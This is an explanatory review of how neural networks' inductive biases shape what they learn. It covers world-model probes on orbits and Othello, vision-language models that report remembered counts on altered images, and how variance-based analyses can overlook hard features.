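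A model needs to do well on both scores. If it always predicts 1, its R-IB is perfect but its D-IB is zero. If it guesses at random, its D-IB matches a perfect learner's but its R-IB is poor. The D-IB matches because the correct answers are assigned to states at random, so they differ between two states half the time, just as the guesses do. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which means their results aren't directly comparable with the toy case.

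The states of a solar system vary continuously, so for orbits the probe uses random linear functions of the state as the answers. It then checks whether the model's predictions for two inputs are close when an oracle's are close, and far apart when the oracle's are far apart. The orbit transformer often failed this test, making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

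### Results on a line and on an Othello board

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two simpler domains. In the lattice problem, an agent moves along a line with up to five positions, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. The agent cannot step off either end. In the board game Othello, each token is the square where a player places a tile, and the state is the whole board.

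They tested five architectures. Three process a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward: the RNN and the LSTM, which are older designs, and Mamba, a newer one. Mamba-2 is a revised version of Mamba, and the fifth architecture is the transformer. After pretraining, the top prediction was always a legal move in the lattice problem, and was legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time in Othello. The table shows the probe's scores for networks fine-tuned from random weights, followed by those for pretrained networks:

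| Architecture | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

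The lattice results are for a line of five positions, and scores were higher on shorter lines. Pretraining raised R-IB in every case except the Othello transformer, whose R-IB stayed the same while its D-IB fell. Its R-IB was already high without pretraining, possibly because of its architecture. Tiles never leave an Othello board, so two games that reach the same board must contain the same moves in a different order. A transformer with random weights may treat such games alike because it is not very sensitive to order.

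The fall in D-IB in all the Othello networks is harder to interpret, because random guessing scores well on D-IB. The untrained RNN has an almost perfect D-IB of 0.99 but an R-IB of only 0.23, which suggests that its predictions are nearly random.

Vafa and colleagues argue that the scores are useful because models with better scores transfer better to new tasks about the board, such as predicting which player has more tiles. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report that its correlations with accuracy on three tasks are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without giving the signs. Recomputing the correlations from their published figures gives the same sizes, but all three are negative. Models with higher ratios did worse, largely because the untrained RNN's high D-IB gives it a high ratio, so the correlations don't support the claim.

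Pretraining did help the Othello transformer learn these tasks about boards, even though its probe scores did not improve. Its accuracy at predicting who had more tiles was 75.4% when it started from random weights and 95.6% after pretraining.

### Why the training objective merges states

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states by which next tokens are legal. In the five-position lattice, all three tokens are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, and the simulation chooses among them at random. The best prediction is therefore the same at all three positions, so telling them apart would not lower the network's loss on the next token. Similarly, two different Othello boards may allow exactly the same moves.

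To test this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those of the true boards. They also computed D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The Othello transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind of pair and 0.625 on the second, so it was more likely to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same moves. The gap was in the same direction for all five architectures in both domains. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, which could account for some of the gap.

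But merging states makes later predictions harder. From position 2 of the lattice, one step left reaches the end of the line, so a second step left is illegal, while from position 3 it is still legal. An RNN has to carry this difference forward in its summary, but a transformer can look back at the earlier tokens and work out the position again at each step. This may be why the transformer had the lowest lattice scores of the five after pretraining.

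In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) examined how the objective has this effect. They trained a transformer on random Othello games and used linear probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The probes were more accurate for squares that affected the legal moves than for squares that didn't, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The probes still recovered the irrelevant squares better than chance.

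To explain this, Rofin and colleagues split every training update into three parts. The direct part improves the prediction of the next token from the representation at the current position. The second, pre-caching, comes from later predictions, because attention lets later positions use what the network computed earlier. The third, circuit sharing, arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one point in the game also runs at others. The direct part helped the network represent relevant squares, pre-caching helped with irrelevant ones, and circuit sharing helped with both. Neither of the first two had a clear effect on the other kind of square.

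The merging is only partial. A network trained to predict the next token keeps some information about squares that are irrelevant to the next move, but it represents them less reliably because the direct part of the training signal doesn't clearly help it learn them.

If the objective is the cause, a different objective should change the bias. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a transformer to predict its own next internal state, in order to make that state a belief state, a summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full history does. Two lattice positions with the same next moves but different futures would need different belief states. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares next-token prediction in chess with objectives that require the network to predict all the legal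 moves or the board itself. A network trained by next-token prediction on games between strong players can't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since both are absent from the data.

### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

A linear probe and an inductive bias probe can give different results on the same network. The linear probe tests whether information about the state is available in the activations, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the model relies on the state when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues add that a linear probe's result can depend on how the state is described. For Othello, describing tiles as black or white gives different results from describing them relative to the player whose turn it is. This choice doesn't affect the inductive bias probe, which uses only whether two states are the same.

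The inductive bias probe has a weakness of its own, because fine-tuning changes the weights and may destroy what the researcher wants to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated it with a transformer of the same size and tried to predict the force in several ways, on 50 test sets unlike the training data:

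| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network's activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Symbolic regression on the frozen network's probe found a formula that approximates Newton's law, with a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term. After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the neurons that changed most, while mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data. In the solar-system experiment, every training example involves the Sun, so fine-tuning doesn't penalize the network for losing its ability to handle other stars.

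Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a network seem to have learned something it hadn't. Internò and colleagues tested networks trained to simulate a supernova, none of which had learned to predict it well. A linear probe recovered the gas's internal energy with a correlation of only about 0.2, correctly indicating that the networks had learned little about it. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71 because the networks had learned the test task itself.

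These results show that the orbit transformer contained more information about force than its fine-tuned predictions suggested. But narrow data can't explain all of Vafa and colleagues' findings, because they obtained the five wrong laws after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. They were also asking a different question, about how the network learns new tasks. If fine-tuning discards the information about force, a scientist who fine-tunes the network to study gravity will get poor results, even though a linear probe could have read the force beforehand. Probing the frozen network is the better test of what it represents.

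### Tokens, context and Kepler's ellipses

Turning positions into tokens may also have contributed to the failure. Two neighbouring bins are almost the same place, but their tokens are unrelated before training, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The best linear fit had an R² of about 0.86, so the network had learned only a rough map of space. In smaller experiments, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

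Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the force depends on distance. This seems too strong, since the same transformer predicted positions very accurately, and Internò and colleagues used a probe to find considerable information about force in deeper layers of a network trained the same way.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues trace this to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with such errors. Ordinary numbers then gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data they tested.

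Even then, a transformer given 100 past positions learned Kepler's account rather than Newton's. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

A short calculation shows why. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $\mathbf{a}_t$ the acceleration, then for small steps

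$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

With only two positions, the network can compute the first two terms by simple arithmetic, but the third requires the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Fitting an ellipse also gives more accurate predictions because it is less sensitive to noise, so an objective that rewards accuracy favours this Keplerian method when the history is long.

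Vafa and colleagues' settings made the force especially hard to detect from recent positions. They rounded positions to bins 1/70 as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. For a planet at that distance from a Sun-like star, the acceleration term over one week is about the width of one bin. At five times that distance, it is 1/25 of a bin, and most of the simulated planets were farther out than that. Rounding therefore hides the force unless the network combines many positions. The problem is much smaller in the half of the data with six-month steps, where the term is nearly 700 times larger.

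Shortening the context alone would not have fixed the original experiment. Liu and colleagues used the same gravitational strength for every orbit, so two positions were enough to determine the next. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varied, so the network would have needed at least a third position to infer it. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes, which show that force could be read from the network's activations, but not that the network would use it to learn a new task.

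The correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues found corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, which is lower than what Liu and colleagues found in a network that had fitted ellipses. The two experiments used different data, but the comparison suggests that a network can contain readable information about force without using gravity to make its predictions.

### Gravity from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in

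Earlier work had recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network with much stronger built-in assumptions. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. A graph network represents things as nodes and the relations between them as edges. In this one, each body was a node and an edge connected every pair.

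The network predicted each body's acceleration in four steps:

1. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network took their relative position and two adjustable numbers, one for each body, and produced a vector.
2. The vector acted on one body, and its exact opposite acted on the other. This is Newton's third law.
3. For each body, the network added up all the vectors acting on it.
4. It divided the total by the body's adjustable number to get the acceleration. This is Newton's second law, so the adjustable number plays the role of mass and the vector plays the role of force.

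Training adjusted the small neural network and the masses together. Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the small network alone, and the formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, but the error fell to 1.6% when the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from.

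Much of the physics was built into the network's design, which specified that forces act between pairs of bodies, that they add up, and how they produce acceleration. The network used only relative positions, so moving the whole solar system would not change its predictions, and random rotations of the training data pushed it toward treating all directions alike. It was also trained to predict the true accelerations, whereas Vafa and colleagues' transformer was trained only on positions. The network still had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance, and Lemos and colleagues say that it could do so only because of the built-in assumptions.

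The same assumptions made the network easy to interpret. Lemos and colleagues knew before training which component would compute the force, so they could isolate it and look for a formula. No component of the transformer was designed for that role, and researchers still disagree about how much physics it learned, even when they accept the same findings about its predictions. The graph network's design also helps to explain its errors. Its mass estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The network can infer a body's mass only from its pull on other bodies, so it had little information about these masses.

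## Vision-language models that count from memory

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. A model that has learned from many pictures of dogs can answer that a dog has four legs without counting them, much as the orbit transformer could continue an ellipse without computing a force. Counting and remembering give the same answer on ordinary photographs. To tell which one a model is doing, researchers use counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing altered so that the usual answer is wrong, such as a dog with five legs.

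### How the picture reaches the language model

In a common design, an image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the projection converts these lists to the length that the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes the patches and the words of the question as one sequence and predicts the answer.

Developers often pretrain the language model on text alone before connecting it to the encoder. Dogs in that text nearly always have four legs, so the model learns to expect four. The probability of the answer "five" then depends on both the patches and this expectation. A strong enough expectation can outweigh clear evidence, as in the prior-odds example with the oatmeal.

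The expectation is useful for some questions. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models on 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, with questions about either the object's colour in the picture or its usual colour. A model needs remembered knowledge to answer the second kind. Questions in counting tests are only about the picture, so the usual answer is an error there.

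Accuracy is the share of answers that match the picture, and the bias rate is the share that match the usual answer, which the researchers write down in advance. If a model answers "five" for 20 of 100 pictures of five-legged dogs, "four" for 70 and something else for 10, its accuracy is 20% and its bias rate is 70%.

### Extra legs and extra stripes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, introduced VLMBias, a collection of 1,392 test images in seven categories. They tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about a set of unaltered images correctly. On the test images their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual one:

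| Test images | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with one extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos with altered parts | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi boards with a piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% | 49.05% |
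| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The illusions raise the average because they are yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%. Without them, mean accuracy is 11.4%. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model could have memorised them. The "usual" answer for a grid is instead the one that the surrounding cells suggest.

The bias rate also shows how predictable a strong prior makes a model. Someone who knew only how many legs each animal normally has could have predicted 94% of the answers about animals without seeing a picture. The models' own signs of doubt would have been little use, because over five runs o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time and reported an average confidence of 91%.

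People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. When people saw it for only a fifth of a second, their accuracy fell to 50%, and they gave the usual number of legs 34% of the time. So people also fall back on expectation when they have little evidence, but the models had the full image available.

Vo and colleagues then removed the background, for example by cutting the relevant object out of a photograph. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points to 35.12%, so the background had been prompting many of the usual answers. But only about half of the answers that changed from the usual one became correct. Other errors rose from 7% to 27%, so weakening the prior also exposed ordinary counting mistakes.

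### Separating memory from poor counting

Many images in VLMBias differ from the usual count by one, so a model that miscounts five legs as four gives the usual answer by accident. Other questions involve large numbers, such as all the pieces on a chessboard. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both problems in *CounterCount*, which has 554 pairs of images. Each pair shows the same scene, once with the usual number of parts and once with an altered number. The counts are mostly small, and some of the changes are large, such as a giraffe with five heads. The main test offers four answers: the altered count, the usual count and two others.

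Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the unaltered images to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures are majority votes among 25 people who had passed a screening test, so a typical individual might do somewhat worse, but this is unlikely to explain the 48-point gap on the altered images.

The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual count. If they had been unable to count and had guessed evenly among the three wrong options, about 33% of their errors would have been the usual count. That comparison is rough, because real miscounts tend to fall near the true number, which is often near the usual one. The bias rate was 39.3% when the models had to supply a number themselves, so the multiple-choice format did not create the pattern.

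Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% with two parts to 20% with seven or more, while accuracy on unaltered images varied without a downward trend. A model that counted the parts in both cases should get worse at both as their number grows. The decline on altered images also suggests that limited counting ability accounts for some of the errors.

The prior was much stronger for some subjects than for others. For insects and other crawling creatures, the models gave the usual count 73% of the time and were right 20% of the time. For houses and other buildings, they gave the usual count 9% of the time and were right 82% of the time. One likely reason is that insects all have the same number of legs, while cottages vary in how many chimneys they have. Crawling creatures also tend to have more parts to count.

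Missing parts misled the models more than extra parts did. The bias rate was 64% to 67% when a part was missing, as with a three-legged cat, and 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Ordinary photographs may also contribute, because one leg is often hidden behind another, and the prior answer of "four" is still correct.

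### Larger and newer models

The two studies disagree about model size. Vo and colleagues found a bias rate of 68% in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 53% in the 7-billion version, and the larger of two Pixtral models was also more biased. They suggest that larger models have memorised more associations. In CounterCount, larger models were more accurate and less biased within most families, with Gemma 3 as the exception. A larger model may have learned more about dogs and also be better at using pictures of them, and the balance between these effects could differ between families. The two pairs of older models that Vo and colleagues compared are not enough to establish that larger models are generally more biased.

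The best model on CounterCount's altered images, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B, scored only 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on unaltered images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. A developer who tested only unaltered images would have wrongly ranked Claude Sonnet 5 above Gemma-4-31B for counting in altered ones.

Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off by default, so the models answered without first working through the problem in text. The two closed models in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, are also weaker than others that OpenAI and Anthropic have released. The results therefore describe quick answers from capable models and don't set a limit on what the strongest systems can do.

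Evidence on other recent models is mixed. When Vo and colleagues added GPT-5 to VLMBias, it scored 30.72% overall, 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on altered objects, logos and medical scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts deliberately mentioned the usual answer before asking the question, which made the test harder than one with neutral prompts.

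Batra (2025) reports a more encouraging result in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, where the model gave the right count for all four of his altered drawings, including a cat with six legs and a flag with seven stripes. But these were simple shapes drawn by a short program, and the cat had the words "Count carefully!" beneath it. Four such drawings cannot show that the model would do well on realistic images.

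### Information that the answer does not reflect

To find out where the extra leg was lost, Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model whose language part has half a billion parameters. They trained linear probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals at three points in the network. For comparison, they did the same with drawings of four or five rectangles:

| What gives the answer | Accuracy on animals | Accuracy on rectangles |
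|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projection | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model itself | 49.71% | 65.52% |

When shown a five-legged animal, the model answered "four" 99.43% of the time. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides this evidence with memorised knowledge.

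The nearly constant answer "four" supports their conclusion better than the gap between the last probe and the model's answer does. That gap is 39 points for animals, but it is almost as large, 34 points, for rectangles, which have no usual number. This small model often fails to turn readable information into a correct answer even when it has little to remember. Traces of image editing may also have helped the animal probe, because an image generator added the fifth leg in a separate step.

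The probe also works from an average of the activations across the sequence, whereas the model computes its answer at the end. Information about the leg could be present around the image patches without reaching that point. Someone who assumed that the last probe showed what the model uses would have expected about 89% accuracy on the animals, but the model did no better than chance. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

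### Directing attention to the extra parts

Alzahrani and colleagues made such a change. They first measured attention from the position that produces the answer to the image patches containing the counted parts. Those patches received 35.2% more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, and 19.6% more for Gemma-3-4B. This is only a correlation, and a large, clear extra ear might both attract attention and be easy to count.

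They then increased the attention directly. Attention gives every patch a positive score and divides by the total, so that the shares add up to one. If the relevant patches have a share $p$ and we multiply their scores by $\alpha$, their new share is

$$p' = \frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + (1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 10% and $\alpha$ at 3, the share rises to 25%. A model computes attention in separate units called heads. Alzahrani and colleagues applied factors of 2 or 3 in the 5% to 10% of heads that already focused most on the relevant region. In some settings they also hid the rest of the image from those heads.

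All 14 open-weight models improved, by 3.3 points on average. The intervention adds no information about the image, so the improvement supports the claim that the models encode part of the evidence and underuse it. But the gain is small beside the 42-point fall in accuracy on altered images, and it is an optimistic estimate because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. The results do not show how much of the failure this underuse explains.

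Vo and colleagues mapped the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it counted the rings in an Audi logo altered to have five rings. In the last layer, the model attended strongly to all five but still answered "four". An attention map, like a probe, can therefore make a model seem to rely on evidence that has little effect on its answer.

### Whether naming the subject matters

Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names in their questions with general ones, such as "animal" for "parrot", and found almost no change in accuracy or bias. They infer that the prior must come from the visual side. Vo and colleagues, however, found that writing the subject's name above the image lowered the accuracy of their five models by 4.49 points on average, and that naming it in the question lowered the accuracy of two models by 4.75 points.

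Differences between categories largely explain the disagreement. When the question named the subject, accuracy fell by 17.53 points for chess pieces and 6.67 for flags, but did not change for animals. Chess accounts for more than half of the average fall. A name probably adds little when the model already recognises an animal, such as a parrot, from its picture, and accuracy on the animals in VLMBias was too low to fall much further.

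Neither result establishes where the model stores the usual count. The experiment with general names shows that the picture is enough to trigger the prior, but not that the prior comes from vision. A model can recognise a parrot from the image and then use what its language part learned about parrots' legs.

### Weakening the prior without retraining

Several methods weaken the prior without changing the model's weights. Alzahrani and colleagues compared four of them on the altered images:

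| Method | Models tested | Change in accuracy | Change in bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warn that some images are altered and counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Amplify attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Of the four methods, only the warning is both easy to apply and usable on any image. Blurring and amplifying attention both require someone to mark the relevant parts beforehand. Even after blurring, the shape of a leg can reveal that it belongs to a bird. This may be one reason blurring helped much less than removing the background did in VLMBias, though the images and models also differed.

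Warnings can lower a model's bias rate without making it count. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini labelled pictures of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because it mostly replaced the usual count with other wrong ones. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 counted, because 68 of the 91 animals had five legs, so copying the number from the five-legged example would have scored about 75%.

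More reasoning had a similar limit. In VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. The models may have reasoned longest about the hardest images, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the drop in accuracy.

Tools such as cropping and zooming help some models. Access to them raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23.18% to 25.08%, but it used them on just 30% of the questions. On those questions it scored 51.59%. Sun and colleagues also supplied ready-made crops and enlargements, so that a closer view did not depend on the model calling a tool. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

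Training a model to point at what it counts made a larger difference. Moondream-2B, a model with only two billion parameters, has a counting mode that lists the coordinates of each object, and Vo and colleagues took the length of the list as its answer. It scored 74.36% on the altered animals, where the five large models had averaged 2.12%. The model can give a remembered "four" as its answer only if it also produces exactly four points, which a user can check against the picture. But the method depends on finding the objects, and Moondream got none of the patterned grids right.

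## Easy and hard features in learned representations

Vo and colleagues' probes could detect information about an extra leg in a model's activations, although the model's answers did not reflect it. Conversely, researchers can overlook information that a network does use, because the information accounts for only a small part of the network's activity.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to give two yes-or-no answers about a string of zeros and ones. The easy answer copies one digit, and the hard one is the parity of four others. The remaining digits are irrelevant. After training on 4,096 examples, the networks gave both answers without error on new strings. Both features also have the same role in the output, since each answer is a weighted sum of the activations in the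 last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the same results.

### Variance explained

A linear probe predicts a feature from the activations. Variance explained comes from the reverse prediction. Let $\phi(I)$ be the list of activations for input $I$, measured from their average, and let $\hat\phi(I)$ be the best linear prediction of that list from the feature's value alone. Then

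$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \hat\phi(I) - \phi(I) \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \phi(I) \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the last hidden layer has two units. The first is 3 or −3, depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total variance and the hard one explains 10%. The sign of each unit still gives its feature without error. If the next layer multiplies the first unit by 1/3 and the second by 1, both features affect the output equally. We could also triple the second unit's activations and divide its outgoing weight by three. The network would compute the same function, but each feature would explain 50% of the variance.

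Variance is therefore a poor measure of how much a network's answers depend on a feature, but it does affect how easily an error changes an answer. In the two-unit layer, an error of 2 in the wrong direction reverses the hard answer but not the easy one. Variance also influences later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature. So a representation can act as a prior on what a model learns next, even if it contains both features.

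### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

One cause is the order of learning. Because of simplicity bias, the networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and parity much later. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing after the networks had mastered it, especially while accuracy on parity was rising fastest. To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on parity alone and added the easy feature afterwards. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance than parity did.

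The other cause is that a network can code a non-linear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Here are two networks that compute it, each with two hidden units:

| Inputs X, Y | XOR | Network A: "X or Y", "X and Y" | Network B: "only X", "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
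| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Network A subtracts its second hidden unit from its first, and network B adds its two hidden units. Both networks compute only XOR, but the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in either hidden layer. The other two thirds reflect which inputs produced that value. No formula can convert one network's activations into the other's, because A has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while B has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). By contrast, the natural ways of coding a linear feature all carry the same information, and a linear formula can convert any of them into any other.

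To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the full pattern of the hard feature's inputs (parity has 16 possible patterns) rather than from the feature's value, which captures any function of those inputs. When the networks learned both features together, the gap in variance between the easy and hard features remained large. When the networks learned the hard feature first and the analysis used all the input patterns, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature had slightly more variance.

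This method probably attributes too much variance to the hard feature, because it counts all activity that depends on the four inputs, whether or not that activity helps compute parity. Even before training, the input patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did. The experiment shows that the two causes together can account for the gap, but only if the hard feature is defined this broadly.

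Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features produce more updates. But part of the effect would appear even if a network coded both features in the same way, because a yes-or-no feature present in a share $p$ of cases has variance $p(1-p)$. This is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, so the rare one would explain only 36% as much.

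### Where the bias weakens or reverses

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the comparison with other designs, including transformers with two parts, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answers. They also tested image networks with and without residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged:

| Network and task | Features that explained more variance |
|---|---|
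| Fully connected, no dropout | Easy ones, with every optimiser tested |
| Fully connected, moderate dropout | Easy ones with SGD and AdaGrad; with most other optimisers the bias eventually vanished or reversed |
| Transformer, letter sequences (end of decoder) | Simpler ones, and those reported earlier in the output |
| Transformer, nested brackets (end of encoder) | Depth of nesting, a property of the whole structure |
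| Convolutional, no residual connections, one object | Colour, the easiest |
| ResNet, one object | Shape, the slowest to learn |
| ResNet, three objects | Colour and texture |

Among the fully connected networks, greater depth increased the gap between easy and hard features, while width made little difference. Lampinen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the biases generally persist across optimisers and under dropout, though this is truer before training finishes than after. With dropout and Adam, the easy feature still dominated when accuracy on the hard one reached 90% to 95%, and the bias reversed later. Developers of large models rarely train until nothing more changes, so the earlier stage may be the better guide to those models. Transformers trained on letter sequences also kept their bias under dropout.

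Colour was the easiest feature for the ResNets to learn, yet shape explained more variance, and adding two irrelevant objects to the image reversed which of the two explained more. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias in an unfamiliar model by assuming that it over-represents simple features. The networks in these experiments were all small and their tasks artificial, although Lampinen and colleagues cite compatible findings by Fel and colleagues in ResNets trained on ImageNet.

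### What principal components leave out

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a network's activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few components to plot the activations or to simplify a model before studying it. In the two-unit layer, the first component is the first unit. Keeping only that component preserves the easy feature perfectly, but the hard feature can then be predicted no better than chance.

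In the trained networks, the first two components showed two clean clusters, split by the easy feature, and the hard feature appeared only in the third. Each additional easy feature moved the hard one back by one component, to the sixth when there were four easy features. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a network's answers after removing components. With two components left, the network was perfect on the easy feature and no better than chance on the hard one. Performance on the hard feature recovered only when they kept at least four components.

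Someone who looked only at a plot of the first two components would conclude that the network had learned a single simple rule. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar weakness, because they are trained to reconstruct activations, and missing a feature with low variance adds little to the reconstruction error.

### Similar networks that compute different things

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks without matching their units. For each network, a researcher measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. The similarity of the networks is the correlation between the two lists of distances.

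Take the two-unit network again and compare it with a network that codes only the easy feature, as ±3, and one that codes only the hard feature, as ±1. The four combinations of features form six pairs, two of each kind:

| The inputs differ in | Network with both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hard feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 6.32 | 6 | 2 |

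The first network has a correlation of 0.998 with the easy-only network but −0.44 with the hard-only one. If every network coded its features as ±1, both correlations would be 0.50. Lampinen and colleagues show the same pattern in trained networks, where those that computed both features looked very much like networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one.

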